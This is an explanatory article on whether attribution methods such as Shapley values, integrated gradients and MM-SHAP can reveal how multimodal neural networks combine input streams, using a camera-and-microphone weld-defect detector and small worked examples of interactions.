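# Can attribution methods show how a network depends on several inputs, and how can that be tested?

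## What does it mean for a network to depend on several inputs?

A multimodal neural network takes several signals at once and produces one output. A hospital system may take an X-ray and the written report, and a driving system may take camera and radar signals. A *stream* is one whole input signal to such a network. Other authors write "channel" or "modality". Liang (2024), in *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence*, defines a modality as a way of perceiving or expressing a natural phenomenon.

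Attribution methods give each part of a network's input a number, the *attribution score*, for its contribution to one particular output. Users also apply these methods to multimodal networks, and often read the scores as showing which input stream the network used or how it combined the streams. Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha (2021), in *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets*, described heat maps from one such method, Grad-CAM, as the common way of interpreting multimodal results. They added that the maps do not establish whether a model uses the correct region.

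The claim that a network depends on both inputs can mean that its output relies on each input, or that the effect of one input depends on what the other contains. The first can be true without the second, so whether attribution scores can support the claim depends on which meaning is intended.

### A weld inspector with a camera and a microphone

In *Explainable Temporal Attention-based Defect Detection For Fillet Joints*, Mobaraki, Asasdi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect five defects in welds made by a robot with a camera and a microphone on its torch. The defects include porosity (gas trapped in the metal) and lack of fusion (molten metal that has not bonded to the adjacent walls). One sub-network turns each second of images, which is 16 frames, into a list of 512 numbers. Another does the same for each second of sound, using a spectrogram (a picture of the sound's frequencies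 over time). The system joins the two lists end to end, gives each successive block a learned weight and adds up the weighted blocks. A classifier then uses the sum to label the weld defective or defect-free.

Detectors of this kind are fairly common in industry research. Stemmer, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Welding Defect Detection Using Audio and Video*, recorded more than 4,000 welds with microphones and a camera, and found that using both audio and video worked better than using either alone. *Multi-modal cross-domain mixed fusion model with dual disentanglement for fault diagnosis* (2025) reports a similar gain for machine faults. Average accuracy over nine tasks was 88.3% with all three signals, compared with 77.5% with vibration alone, 42.7% with sound alone and 29.3% with current alone.

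Such gains do not show how a given detector uses its input streams, which can matter a good deal in a factory. *Physic-HM* (2025), a proposal for industrial anomaly detection, describes how a network that has come to rely on its images would likely ignore an anomaly in the sensor readings and pass a faulty part as normal. An engineer who believed the detector was also monitoring the sensors would have no warning.

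### Where the streams meet

*Fusion* is the step at which a network combines its streams. In early fusion, the raw or barely processed signals enter one network together. This requires the signals to share a time resolution and scale, which sensors as different as microphones and humidity probes rarely do, as Mohamady, Burchard and Van Laerhoven (2026) point out in *A Comparison of Fusion Techniques for Multi-Modal Human Activity Recognition*. Many designs therefore give each stream its own sub-network, an encoder, which turns the signal into a list of numbers called an embedding. The network then joins the embeddings and classifies the result, as the weld detector does. In late fusion at the decision level, each stream has its own complete classifier, and a final rule, such as a weighted sum, combines their outputs.

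Attention-based fusion lets the content of one stream determine what the network takes from another. In cross-modal attention, the network computes a query from one stream, such as the sound, and compares it with each part of another, such as the image. Parts that match the query well get more weight in the network's later computation.

Names for types of fusion vary between papers. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) uses "early fusion" for joining an image embedding to a text embedding, while Mohamady and colleagues call the same operation "late embedding fusion". Checking where a network combines its inputs is safer than relying on the label.

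A network's design limits how it can combine its input streams. Mohamady and colleagues note that a weighted sum of separate predictions cannot represent that humid air together with repetitive arm movement is stronger evidence than either signal alone. Joining the streams' embeddings removes that limit only if a later part of the network can model interactions between them. If a single linear layer follows, the score is still a weighted sum over the first embedding plus another over the second, so neither stream can change the other's effect on the score.

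A more elaborate fusion method also does not guarantee a better network, or one in which the streams modify one another's effects. The same team compared seven fusion methods, all with identical encoders, on 61 hours of household activities recorded as wrist motion, sound and humidity. They scored each method by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averages over all classes and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. A gated sum, in which the network sets a weight for each stream sample by sample, reached 0.827, and joining the embeddings reached 0.817. Cross-modal attention reached 0.795 and the weighted sum of verdicts 0.747, while the best single stream, sound, reached 0.734. The team attributes the elaborate methods' weaker results to the small number of streams and participants. Cross-modal attention allows the streams to modify one another's effects, but an engineer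 still has to find out whether they do.

### How attribution works, and what stands in for a missing stream

Most attribution methods belong to one of three families. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each input value changed very slightly. Grad-CAM, which Mobaraki and colleagues applied to both the images and the spectrograms, uses gradients at a late layer of the network instead and produces a coarse heat map. Occlusion methods cover or replace part of the input and measure how much the output changes.

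Shapley-type methods come from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides the proceeds of a game among its players. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes a procedure that adds the inputs one at a time in some order and credits each with the resulting change in output. The Shapley value of an input is its average credit over all possible orders.

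Occlusion and Shapley-type methods require the network to run without some of its input. An ordinary network has no setting for "absent", so the analyst has to replace the missing signal with a *reference input*, or baseline, such as zeros, a grey image, the average over the training data, or the signal from another sample. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* warns that this choice has a large effect on the explanation, since the scores divide up the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the reference. For the weld detector's microphone, zeros would mean total silence, which a working torch never produces. A recording from a good weld would be more realistic, but it would change the question to how this weld differs from a good one.

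Dhamdhere and colleagues consider single-feature scores useful, for example for detecting when a model relies on words associated with a protected group. But they note that these scores show only the importance of individual features, not the rest of the network's logic. Measuring interactions between features requires a separate quantity.

### Main effects and interaction

Let f(A,B) be a network's output when both streams carry their actual signals, and let 0 stand for the reference input. Four runs cover every combination: f(A,B), f(A,0), f(0,B) and f(0,0). The *main effect* of stream A is f(A,0) − f(0,0), the change in output when A's actual signal replaces its reference while B stays at its reference. The main effect of B is f(0,B) − f(0,0).

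The *interaction* is whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting both main effects:

f(A,B) − f(A,0) − f(0,B) + f(0,0)

The interaction also equals [f(A,B) − f(0,B)] − [f(A,0) − f(0,0)], which is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. It is zero when B does not change the effect of A.

A network is *additive* if its output is a sum of terms that each depend on only one stream: f(A,B) = g(A) + h(B). Its interaction is then zero on every sample and for every choice of reference. A zero on one sample is much weaker evidence that a network is additive, because its streams may well interact on other samples.

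For example, a machine-fault detector might take a recording as stream A and an image as stream B. In one sample, the recording contains a knocking sound and the image shows a crack. The output is the log-odds of a fault, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a fault and the probability of no fault. Log-odds of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to fault probabilities of 50%, about 73% and about 88%. Three networks all output 0 with neither stream and 2 with both, and differ only in their outputs when one stream is present alone.

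| Network | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | independence |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +2 | synergy |
| OR | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2 | redundancy |

In the additive network, the knock and the crack each add 1 to the output, whether or not the other is present. In the AND network, the output changes only when both are present. In the OR network, either sign produces the full change, and adding the other has no further effect. Each stream has a Shapley value of 1 in all three networks, even though the networks combine the two signs differently.

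This pattern was studied before it was applied to neural networks. In *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria*, Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick (2008) considered a person who judges options by two equally important criteria. An option that is good on both has value 1. The criteria are complementary if an option that is good on only one has value close to 0, substitutive if its value is 1, and non-interacting if its value is exactly one half. Recent work on explaining networks uses the same signs. In both *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) and *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025), a positive interaction means complementarity and a negative one means redundancy.

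The table also shows how the two claims about dependence differ. *Reliance* on a stream is the change in a trained network's output, or in its error, when that stream is replaced. With the image in place, replacing the recording changes the output of the additive network by 1, the AND network by 2 and the OR network by 0. The additive network relies on both streams without any interaction between them, so evidence of reliance on both streams does not show whether they interact. Evidence of interaction, however, is also evidence of some reliance on both. If the interaction is not zero, the effect of A with B present differs from its effect with B absent. At least one of those effects is therefore not zero, and the output must respond to A in some circumstances. The same argument holds for B.

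The OR network also shows how easily the first claim can go wrong. Its reliance on the recording is 0 when the image is present and 2 when the image is missing, so we can't say whether it relies on the recording without specifying whether the image is present.

Two choices by the analyst affect the size of an interaction, and sometimes its sign. One is the scale of the output. The additive network has no interaction in log-odds, but on the probability scale its output goes from 0.50 to 0.73 with one stream and to 0.88 with both, which gives an interaction of about −0.08. Probabilities flatten out as they approach 1, so the second piece of evidence appears to add less than the first. For the same reason, a detector that sums the probabilities of two separate classifiers is additive on the probability scale but generally not in log-odds.

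The interaction also depends on the choice of reference input, so it is hard to interpret when reported without both its scale and its reference. Suppose the AND network outputs 2ab, where a and b run from 0 (no sign of a fault) to 1 (a clear sign), and both are 1 in the input being explained. With 0 as the reference, both main effects are 0 and the interaction is 2. With the midpoint 0.5 as the reference, the output is 0.5 at the reference and 1 when one stream returns to 1. Each main effect is now 0.5, and the interaction falls to 2 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

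With a third stream, C, the interaction of A and B may depend on whether C is present. The Shapley interaction index, a standard generalisation, averages over such contexts. For three streams, it is the mean of the interaction with C absent and the interaction with C present. An index of zero therefore means no interaction on average, which could result from +2 in one context and −2 in the other.

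### Redundant data and redundant networks

Evidence can itself be redundant or synergistic, before a network processes it. Two streams are redundant if they carry the same usable evidence about the answer, so that either can replace the other. They are synergistic if some of the evidence is available only from both together. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a scheme from information theory to divide the information two streams carry about a label into four amounts: a redundant part, a part unique to each stream, and a synergistic part. If the knock and the crack each occur exactly when the machine is faulty, and half of the machines are faulty, the data contain one bit of redundant information and no unique or synergistic information. Suppose instead that the two signs occur independently, each half the time, and a machine is faulty exactly when only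 one of them is present. Then neither sign alone gives any information about the fault, and the whole bit is synergistic.

The interaction in a network need not match how the inputs are related in its training data. In the first of those two cases, knock and crack always appear together or not at all. The data then contain only the "neither" and "both" columns of the table, where the three networks give identical outputs. They are therefore equally accurate on every sample that occurs, even though one requires both signs and another needs only one. Their outputs differ when one sign is detected without the other, as can happen when the microphone fails. Liang similarly distinguishes connections between streams, which exist in the data, from interactions, which arise only when a system processes the streams together.

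Correlated inputs also complicate the readings in the table. *InstaSHAP* (2025) cautions that when inputs are correlated, a single measure can mix true synergy with the effect of information the inputs share, and it defines the two separately. The word "redundancy" beside the OR network is therefore best read as describing how that network responds, and any overlap in the data has to be established separately.

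### Related, useful and used

Much of the confusion about multimodal networks comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether an input stream is statistically related to the answer, which concerns the data alone. The second is whether the stream helps to predict the answer, given the other streams. This concerns what a good predictor could gain, and testing it usually requires comparing networks trained with and without the stream. The third, and the only one about a particular trained network, is whether that network uses the stream.

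Humidity in the household recordings shows how the first two can differ, because it is related to some of the answers but almost useless for the task as a whole. Humidity changes when someone waters plants or empties a dishwasher, and the sensor helps the network recognize those two activities. But Mohamady and colleagues found that removing humidity changed the overall score by less than a percentage point, and a network given only humidity scored 0.088, near chance. A network trained on all three streams could still respond to humidity, whether or not that improves its predictions.

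An input's usefulness can also depend heavily on which other inputs are available. For detecting lack of fusion in welds, the simplest detectors of Mobaraki and colleagues scored an F1 of 0.58 from images, 0.16 from sound and 0.92 from both. Sound looks nearly useless by itself, but adding it to images greatly improved the score. This improvement doesn't show that the inputs interact inside the combined detector, since an additive network can also gain a lot by summing two weak pieces of evidence.

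The same study shows how an answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to another. The team names a "preferred modality" for each defect and chooses sound for porosity. It relies partly on a silhouette score, which measures how cleanly defective and defect-free samples separate in the data. The score is 0.16 for sound and 0.13 for images, which bears on whether sound is related to porosity. The team also relies on the F1 scores of single-stream networks, 0.60 for sound and 0.52 for images, which bear on whether sound is useful. The paper's conclusion then describes the preferred modality "as used in our proposed models", but neither measure shows which modality those models use.

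The paper's own results give reason to doubt the step. The choice was based on F1 scores from the simplest detectors. The order is reversed in the final design, which adds time and attention. There, the image-only network reaches 0.98 on porosity and the sound-only network 0.85. The first link, between sound and porosity, may also be partly an artefact of the experiment, because the welder produced porosity deliberately, with grease or a fan, and a microphone on the torch could in principle pick up the fan.

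The detector's attention weights cannot show how much it relies on the camera and how much on the microphone. Each weight applies to a whole block of joined image and sound features, so the weights only distribute importance over time. To find out whether the trained detector uses sound when it reports porosity, someone would have to run that same detector with another signal in place of the sound and see whether its output changes.

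## What can one attribution score per input show?

An engineer who wants to know whether the weld detector uses its microphone might compute attribution scores before trying any substitute recordings. Attribution methods usually produce one number per input. How much the engineer can conclude about the detector from these numbers depends on how the method calculates them.

### Three ways to calculate a score

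Input times gradient is the simplest of the common methods. For an input value xᵢ and a network output f, the score is

xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

In a linear network, the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ equals the weight on xᵢ, so the score, which is the gradient times the input, is exactly what xᵢ adds to the output. For other networks, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider this product a reasonable starting point, but they give a simple case in which it fails. The output of a network with one input rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

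Their own method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x. It averages the gradient along that line and multiplies the average by the distance between the two values:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. A program approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are enough in most cases.

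For the Shapley value, two streams allow only two orders, so the value of stream A is the mean of its effect when it comes first and its effect when it comes second:

φ(A) = ½[f(A,0) − f(0,0)] + ½[f(A,B) − f(0,B)]

An image of 100 by 100 pixels has far too many orders for an exact calculation over pixels, but an exact calculation over two whole streams takes only four runs of the network.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are both *complete*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the reference. For two streams, this difference is f(A,B) − f(0,0). Completeness matters when the output is itself a quantity of interest, such as an insurance premium. It also helps developers check the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues advise comparing the sum of the scores with the actual difference, and using more points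 if the two disagree. But completeness does not guarantee that an individual score equals the change in output from removing that input.

### The same scores for three different networks

The output of all three fault detectors from the previous section goes from 0 with neither sign to 2 with both, and each stream has a Shapley value of 1. With the outputs for one sign alone, the calculation for the recording is

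- additive: ½(1 − 0) + ½(2 − 1) = 1
- AND: ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 1
- OR: ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 1

and the image has the same value in each case. This result is not peculiar to the Shapley value. In each network the two streams play identical roles, so any method that treats interchangeable inputs alike must give them equal scores. If the method is also complete, the scores must sum to 2. That leaves only (1, 1), whether the network uses the signs independently, needs both or needs only one.

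The interaction has not vanished from the calculation. The second bracket in the formula, the effect of A when B is present, equals the main effect of A plus the interaction. Averaging the two brackets gives

φ(A) = main effect of A + ½ × interaction

so each stream receives half of the interaction. The table gives each network a formula in a and b, the strengths of the two signs, with both at 1 in the actual input and 0 in the reference.

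| Network | Output | Main effect of each stream | Half the interaction | Shapley value of each stream | Input times gradient for each stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | a + b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 2ab | 0 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| OR | 2(a + b − ab) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients also gives 1 to each stream in all three networks. Input times gradient distinguishes the networks, and here its scores match those from occluding one stream at a time. It can distinguish them because it is not complete. In the AND network, its scores add up to 4, although the output changed by only 2.

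With two streams, the sum of the occlusion scores minus the total change equals the interaction. This is 4 − 2 = +2 in the AND network and 0 − 2 = −2 in the OR network. But a user who sees only the scores (2, 2) cannot distinguish the AND network from an additive one in which each stream adds 2. Telling them apart also requires the total change, which attribution maps rarely display.

### How fourteen methods divide an interaction

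The equal split is one case of a more general pattern. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023), Deng, Zou and colleagues derived a common form for the scores of all fourteen methods. They start with a Taylor expansion, which rewrites a smooth function as a sum of terms. Each term combines a derivative at the reference with powers of the inputs' differences from their reference values. Terms that contain only one input make up that input's independent effect, and terms that contain several inputs make up interaction effects. An interaction term becomes zero if any of its inputs returns to its reference value.

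Adding all the terms that contain exactly the same set of inputs S gives the interaction effect J(S). Deng and colleagues prove that this equals a standard quantity from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend. For two streams the dividend is the interaction from the previous section, and the independent effects ψ are the main effects. The score of input i then has the form

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ψ(j) + Σ_S w_{i,S} J(S)

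where the weights w are the proportions in which a method distributes each effect among the inputs. On this account, the methods differ mainly in their weights.

Their example is a network that recognizes a study room, with an output of 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three present, the output is 5. The Shapley value divides the interaction of 2 equally among the three objects, so the book gets 3 + 2/3 and the desk and lamp get 2/3 each. Occlusion gives the whole interaction to each object, so the book gets 5 and the desk and lamp get 2 each, which adds up to 9.

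Integrated gradients divides each interaction term in proportion to the exponents of its inputs. For x₁²x₂x₃², the shares are 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, whereas the Shapley value gives each input a third. Integrated gradients therefore depends on the shape of the function between the reference and the input. If the AND network computed 2a²b instead of 2ab, its four outputs in the earlier table and its Shapley values would stay the same, but its integrated gradients would change from (1, 1) to (4/3, 2/3).

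Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful division. A method should cover nearly all of the expansion, give no part of an effect to an input that has no role in it, and distribute each effect completely, so that the shares add up to the effect. Six of the fourteen methods satisfy all three: the Shapley value, integrated gradients, expected gradients (which averages integrated gradients over many references), Deep SHAP, and two versions of DeepLIFT. Deep SHAP and DeepLIFT pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer.

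| Principle | Methods that fail it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low approximation error | Input times gradient, Grad-CAM, LRP-ε | They use only first-order terms |
| No allocation to unrelated inputs | Patch occlusion, Deep Taylor, LRP-αβ | They can credit an input with an interaction among other inputs |
| Complete allocation | Single-input occlusion, patch occlusion, prediction difference | They give the whole interaction to every input in it |

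The LRP methods and Deep Taylor also work backwards through the layers. Prediction difference is occlusion averaged over several replacement values. Grad-CAM, which Mobaraki and colleagues used on the weld detector, is one of the methods that fail the first principle.

The first row needs some caution because Deng and colleagues define independent effects by derivatives at the reference, while input times gradient uses the derivative at the actual input. In the AND network, the derivative is 0 at the reference and 2 at the actual input, so the score of 2 comes entirely from the interaction, even though their account classifies it as an independent effect.

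Their experimental check is also fairly narrow. They compared seven methods' actual scores with the predicted scores on polynomials and small networks trained on handwritten digits, and the average error was at most 2.69%. But the references were noisy copies of the input, so the check provides little evidence about more distant references, such as a black image or silence, for which the neglected higher-order terms could matter more. Deng and colleagues caution that a method can satisfy all three principles without being ideal.

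### Why a fair division does not reveal an interaction

A method can divide every interaction fairly between the inputs without showing that any interaction exists. Two streams have three effects (two main effects and an interaction), but a complete method reports only two scores. Shapley values of (1, 1) are compatible with an interaction I of any size, as long as each main effect is 1 − I/2. For example, each stream could lower the output by 4 when it appears alone, while an interaction of +10 brings the joint output up to 2. The gap grows with the number of streams, and three streams already have seven effects but only three scores.

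An additive network with output 11/3 × book + 2/3 × desk + 2/3 × lamp has the same Shapley values as the study-room network when all three objects are present. But removing the lamp lowers the additive network's output by 2/3 and the study-room network's output by 2. For any list of scores from a method that is complete and *linear*, some additive network has the same scores. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Such scores alone therefore can't show that inputs interact.

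Unequal scores don't help either. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two numbers, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley value splits it equally. The output is zero if either number is zero, so the entire change is an interaction. Both methods are complete, and the researchers call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective". Someone who saw only the integrated gradients scores of 1 and 0 could easily conclude that the network uses a single input.

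One remedy is to score groups of inputs as well as individual inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that per-feature scores cannot represent certain very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for group scores. In the fault detector, a separate score for the knock and crack together would supply the missing third number.

### The impossibility theorems

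Showing how inputs interact is a demanding task for attribution scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied the less demanding question of what happens to the output if one feature changes somewhat and the others stay the same. A rejected loan applicant asks this when deciding whether a higher credit score would help. A radiologist asks it when checking whether a network responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

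Suppose a detector has only a microphone and outputs 0 for silence and 2 for a knock of strength 1. With silence as the reference, any complete method gives the recording of the knock a score of 2, whether the output rises steadily with the knock's strength, reaches 2 at half strength and stays there, or climbs to 3 at three-quarters strength and then falls back to 2. The score therefore doesn't show whether a slightly louder knock would raise the output, as in the first case, leave it unchanged, as in the second, or lower it, as in the third.

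Bilodeau and colleagues turned this into a general result by treating the user's conclusion as a hypothesis test. The user sees the score and chooses between two descriptions of the network, for instance that its output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the least favourable network that fits the description. Someone who ignores the score and flips a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity that sum to 1. The main theorem states that no test based on a complete and linear method can do better:

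specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

This covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the reference includes values outside the small neighbourhood in question. Second, the set of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Networks of moderate size built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, generally meet this condition. The proof resembles the microphone example. A complete score depends on the output at the reference, so changing the network far from the input can produce any score without affecting its behaviour nearby. The theorem concerns one feature at a time, but Bilodeau and colleagues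 extend it to groups of features, such as a whole stream.

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether scores work for the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer further evidence, including a calculation for the curves axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a range of references, the sign of a complete and linear score differed from the sign of the slope at x = 1 in between a quarter and a half of cases.

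The other is an experiment with ten trained networks for each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. The researchers varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and compared the change in output with what the scores suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every comparison. Simpler local methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image tests used individual pixels, which is a harsh test, and they do not show how well a score for a whole stream would do.

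Users can still draw some reliable conclusions. If the network is known to be linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour. The gradient also correctly shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network repeatedly on altered inputs. In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels and the network's output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect a response of more than 1% to a 5% change with over 90% probability and no false alarms. That is a lot of computation for a question about ten pixels, but it measures the behaviour directly.

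### A narrower question

One reply to these results is that they test attribution on a task it was not designed for. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as the narrow problem of dividing a single prediction among its features, and stress that the division has meaning only relative to the chosen reference and rules. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) distinguishes dividing an output among features from finding which features to change to get a different prediction. The Shapley value is a correct answer for all three fault detectors if the question is how much of the change from a stated reference a stated rule assigns to each stream.

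The reply is sound, and it also leads to better practice when users decide on their question first. Albini, Dervovic and colleagues (2021) wanted scores that would help people obtain a better decision, so in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* they built the reference from inputs that would have led to a different outcome. Their method outperformed existing ones on public datasets by their own measure of usefulness for this purpose, though they tested it only on ensembles of decision trees.

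One attribution score per input does not justify the broader conclusions that users often draw. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could have produced the prediction. They found that SHAP scores are informative about decision trees of small depth, but not about decision trees in general. They also note earlier work showing that SHAP recovers the terms of the sum in additive models. An engineer who knows from a detector's design that it adds up two separate streams can therefore read each stream's contribution from the scores. However, the scores cannot establish that the detector is additive, because the AND and OR networks produce the same scores.

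Scores can provide some evidence of reliance, the first of the two meanings of dependence. If the recording's Shapley value is not zero, then adding the recording must change the output when the image is present, when it is absent, or both. A value of zero does not rule out reliance, because the recording's effects can cancel. In an exclusive-or, for example, adding the recording raises the output by 1 when the image is absent and lowers it by 1 when the image is present.

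Even a non-zero score shows that the network depends on a stream only if the method actually replaces missing streams. Some versions of SHAP instead average the output over the cases in the data that match the known inputs. Suppose a detector outputs 2 for a knock in the recording and 0 otherwise, and does not use the image. In the data, half of the machines have both a knock and a visible crack, and the rest have neither. For a machine with both, the average output is 1 when neither stream is known and 2 when either is known, because a crack in the image implies a knock in the recording. Each stream then has a Shapley value of ½(2 − 1) + ½(2 − 2) = ½, so the unused image gets as much credit as the recording. If the method replaced missing streams with independent samples, the scores would be 1 for the recording and 0 for the image. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations of the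 same problem with features irrelevant to the model.

Correlated streams also limit what one network's scores can show about the task. Several equally accurate networks may use the knock and the crack to different degrees, and their scores will differ accordingly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that rankings of strongly correlated features face unavoidable trade-offs. The paper attributes the problem to explaining a single model, and accepts that SHAP "correctly computes Shapley values for each model".

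Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, wrote in their conclusion that they had not addressed "the interactions between the input features" or the logic of the network. When they applied the method to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms in one molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. That seemed odd, so they examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. The scores gave them reason to suspect a problem, but they had to inspect the network itself to learn how it combined its inputs.

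## Can feature scores be added up into a share for each input stream?

The fault detectors in the previous section had one score per stream, but real attribution maps have a score for every image patch, word or slice of sound. An engineer who wants to know how much the weld detector uses its microphone therefore has to combine many scores. A common approach is to add up the scores within each stream and report the result as a percentage, such as "60% text". *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) introduced a measure of this kind for networks that take an image and a text, and several later studies have adopted it.

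### From patches and words to a percentage

For one image and its text, MM-SHAP works as follows.

1. Divide the image into patches and the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Longer texts get more and smaller patches, so that both streams have roughly the same number of features. Most samples in the 2022 experiments had 16 patches.
2. Mask random subsets of the features. A mask symbol replaces each masked token, and zeros replace the pixels of each masked patch.
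3. Run the network on each masked version and estimate a Shapley value for every feature. There are 2ᵖ possible subsets of p features, so the method samples only 2p + 1 of them. An ordinary caption and its image have about 40 features, which means 81 runs.
4. Take the absolute value of each Shapley value.
5. Add up the absolute values within each stream.
6. Divide each stream's sum by the total for both streams.

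If φⱼ is the Shapley value of feature j, the text share is

Σ_text |φⱼ| / (Σ_text |φⱼ| + Σ_image |φⱼ|)

and the image share is the remainder. Parcalabescu and Frank take absolute values because they want to know whether a feature is active, whichever way it moves the output. Averaging the shares over many samples gives a figure for a whole dataset.

### The argument against using accuracy

Earlier tests measured the importance of the image by how much accuracy fell without it. Parcalabescu and Frank give two cases in which this measure fails. In the first, the network's answer is wrong both with and without the image, so the difference in accuracy is zero even if the image caused the wrong answer. In the second, the network decides whether an image matches a caption. When the two don't match, swapping in another random image still leaves a mismatch. The network is right both times and the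 difference is again zero, although it may have compared the image with the caption.

Both cases are good reasons to measure the network's output rather than its correctness, but they don't support absolute sums or percentages in particular, because measuring reliance doesn't require a correct answer either.

The 2022 experiments covered six models, all small by current standards. On a benchmark of captions with one altered phrase, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56.0% and 62.4% for four versions of ALBEF. The ALBEF versions differed only in their fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a task. The text share was lowest for the version trained to find the object that a phrase describes and highest for the version trained to answer questions about images. The question-answering version had lost the ability to match images with captions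 and rejected every correct caption, so an accuracy-based measure would have revealed little about how it used each input.

Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that different models rely more on different streams, whereas earlier studies had found that all models rely more on the same one. But the shares also depend heavily on the inputs. LXMERT's text share was 35.5% for photographs with their own captions and 62.8% for the same kind of photographs with random captions.

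They also found almost no correlation between the shares and accuracy, usually around 0.02, and took this as a sign that MM-SHAP measures something other than accuracy. It does, but a poor measure of how a network uses its streams could also be unrelated to accuracy.

### Thirty-six patches and one word

Suppose an image has 36 patches, each with a score of magnitude 0.1 that is pure noise, and the text is a single word with a score of 1.0. The absolute scores add up to 3.6 for the image and 1.0 for the word, so the image gets 3.6/4.6, or 78%. If half the patch scores are positive and half are negative, their signed sum is zero, and the word accounts for the entire change in output.

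MM-SHAP keeps the two streams at similar lengths, so it would not normally compare 36 patches with one word. With 35 more words that also have noise scores of size 0.1, the image's share falls from 78% to 3.6/8.1, or 44%. That is much better, but the patches' net contribution is still zero.

The noise can come from the estimation itself, because the method samples so few subsets. Parcalabescu and Frank expect these fluctuations to average out over a dataset. That holds for signed scores but not for absolute ones. If a patch has no effect and its estimates follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.125, their average is zero, but their average absolute value is about 0.1. Adding samples to the dataset will not remove that error, but more masked runs per sample will reduce it.

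Signed sums avoid this problem, but they can still depend on how finely each stream is divided into features. Suppose the AND fault detector outputs 2 only if the recording contains a knock and the image shows a crack across three patches, all of which must be visible. If the recording counts as one feature, each of the four features gets 0.5, so the image totals 1.5 and the recording 0.5, a split of 75% to 25%. If the crack covered 36 patches, the image's share would be 36/37, or about 97%. Treating each stream as a single player gives each a score of 1 in both cases.

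| Method | Opposite scores within a stream | Number of features | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute scores | Both increase the total | More features tend to increase the total | Same as the output, but the totals no longer add up to its change |
| Signed sum | They cancel | Affects the total if features interact | Same as the output, and the totals add up to its change |
| Each stream as one player | Only the stream's net effect counts | No effect | Same as the output, and the values add up to its change |

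Dividing each stream's score by the total removes the units. A split of 67% to 33% could come from values of 2 and 1 in log-odds, or from 0.02 and 0.01, which would hardly affect a decision. *Lluna* (2026), a study of models that must work when streams are missing, avoids this by treating each stream as one player and reporting signed values in the units of the task.

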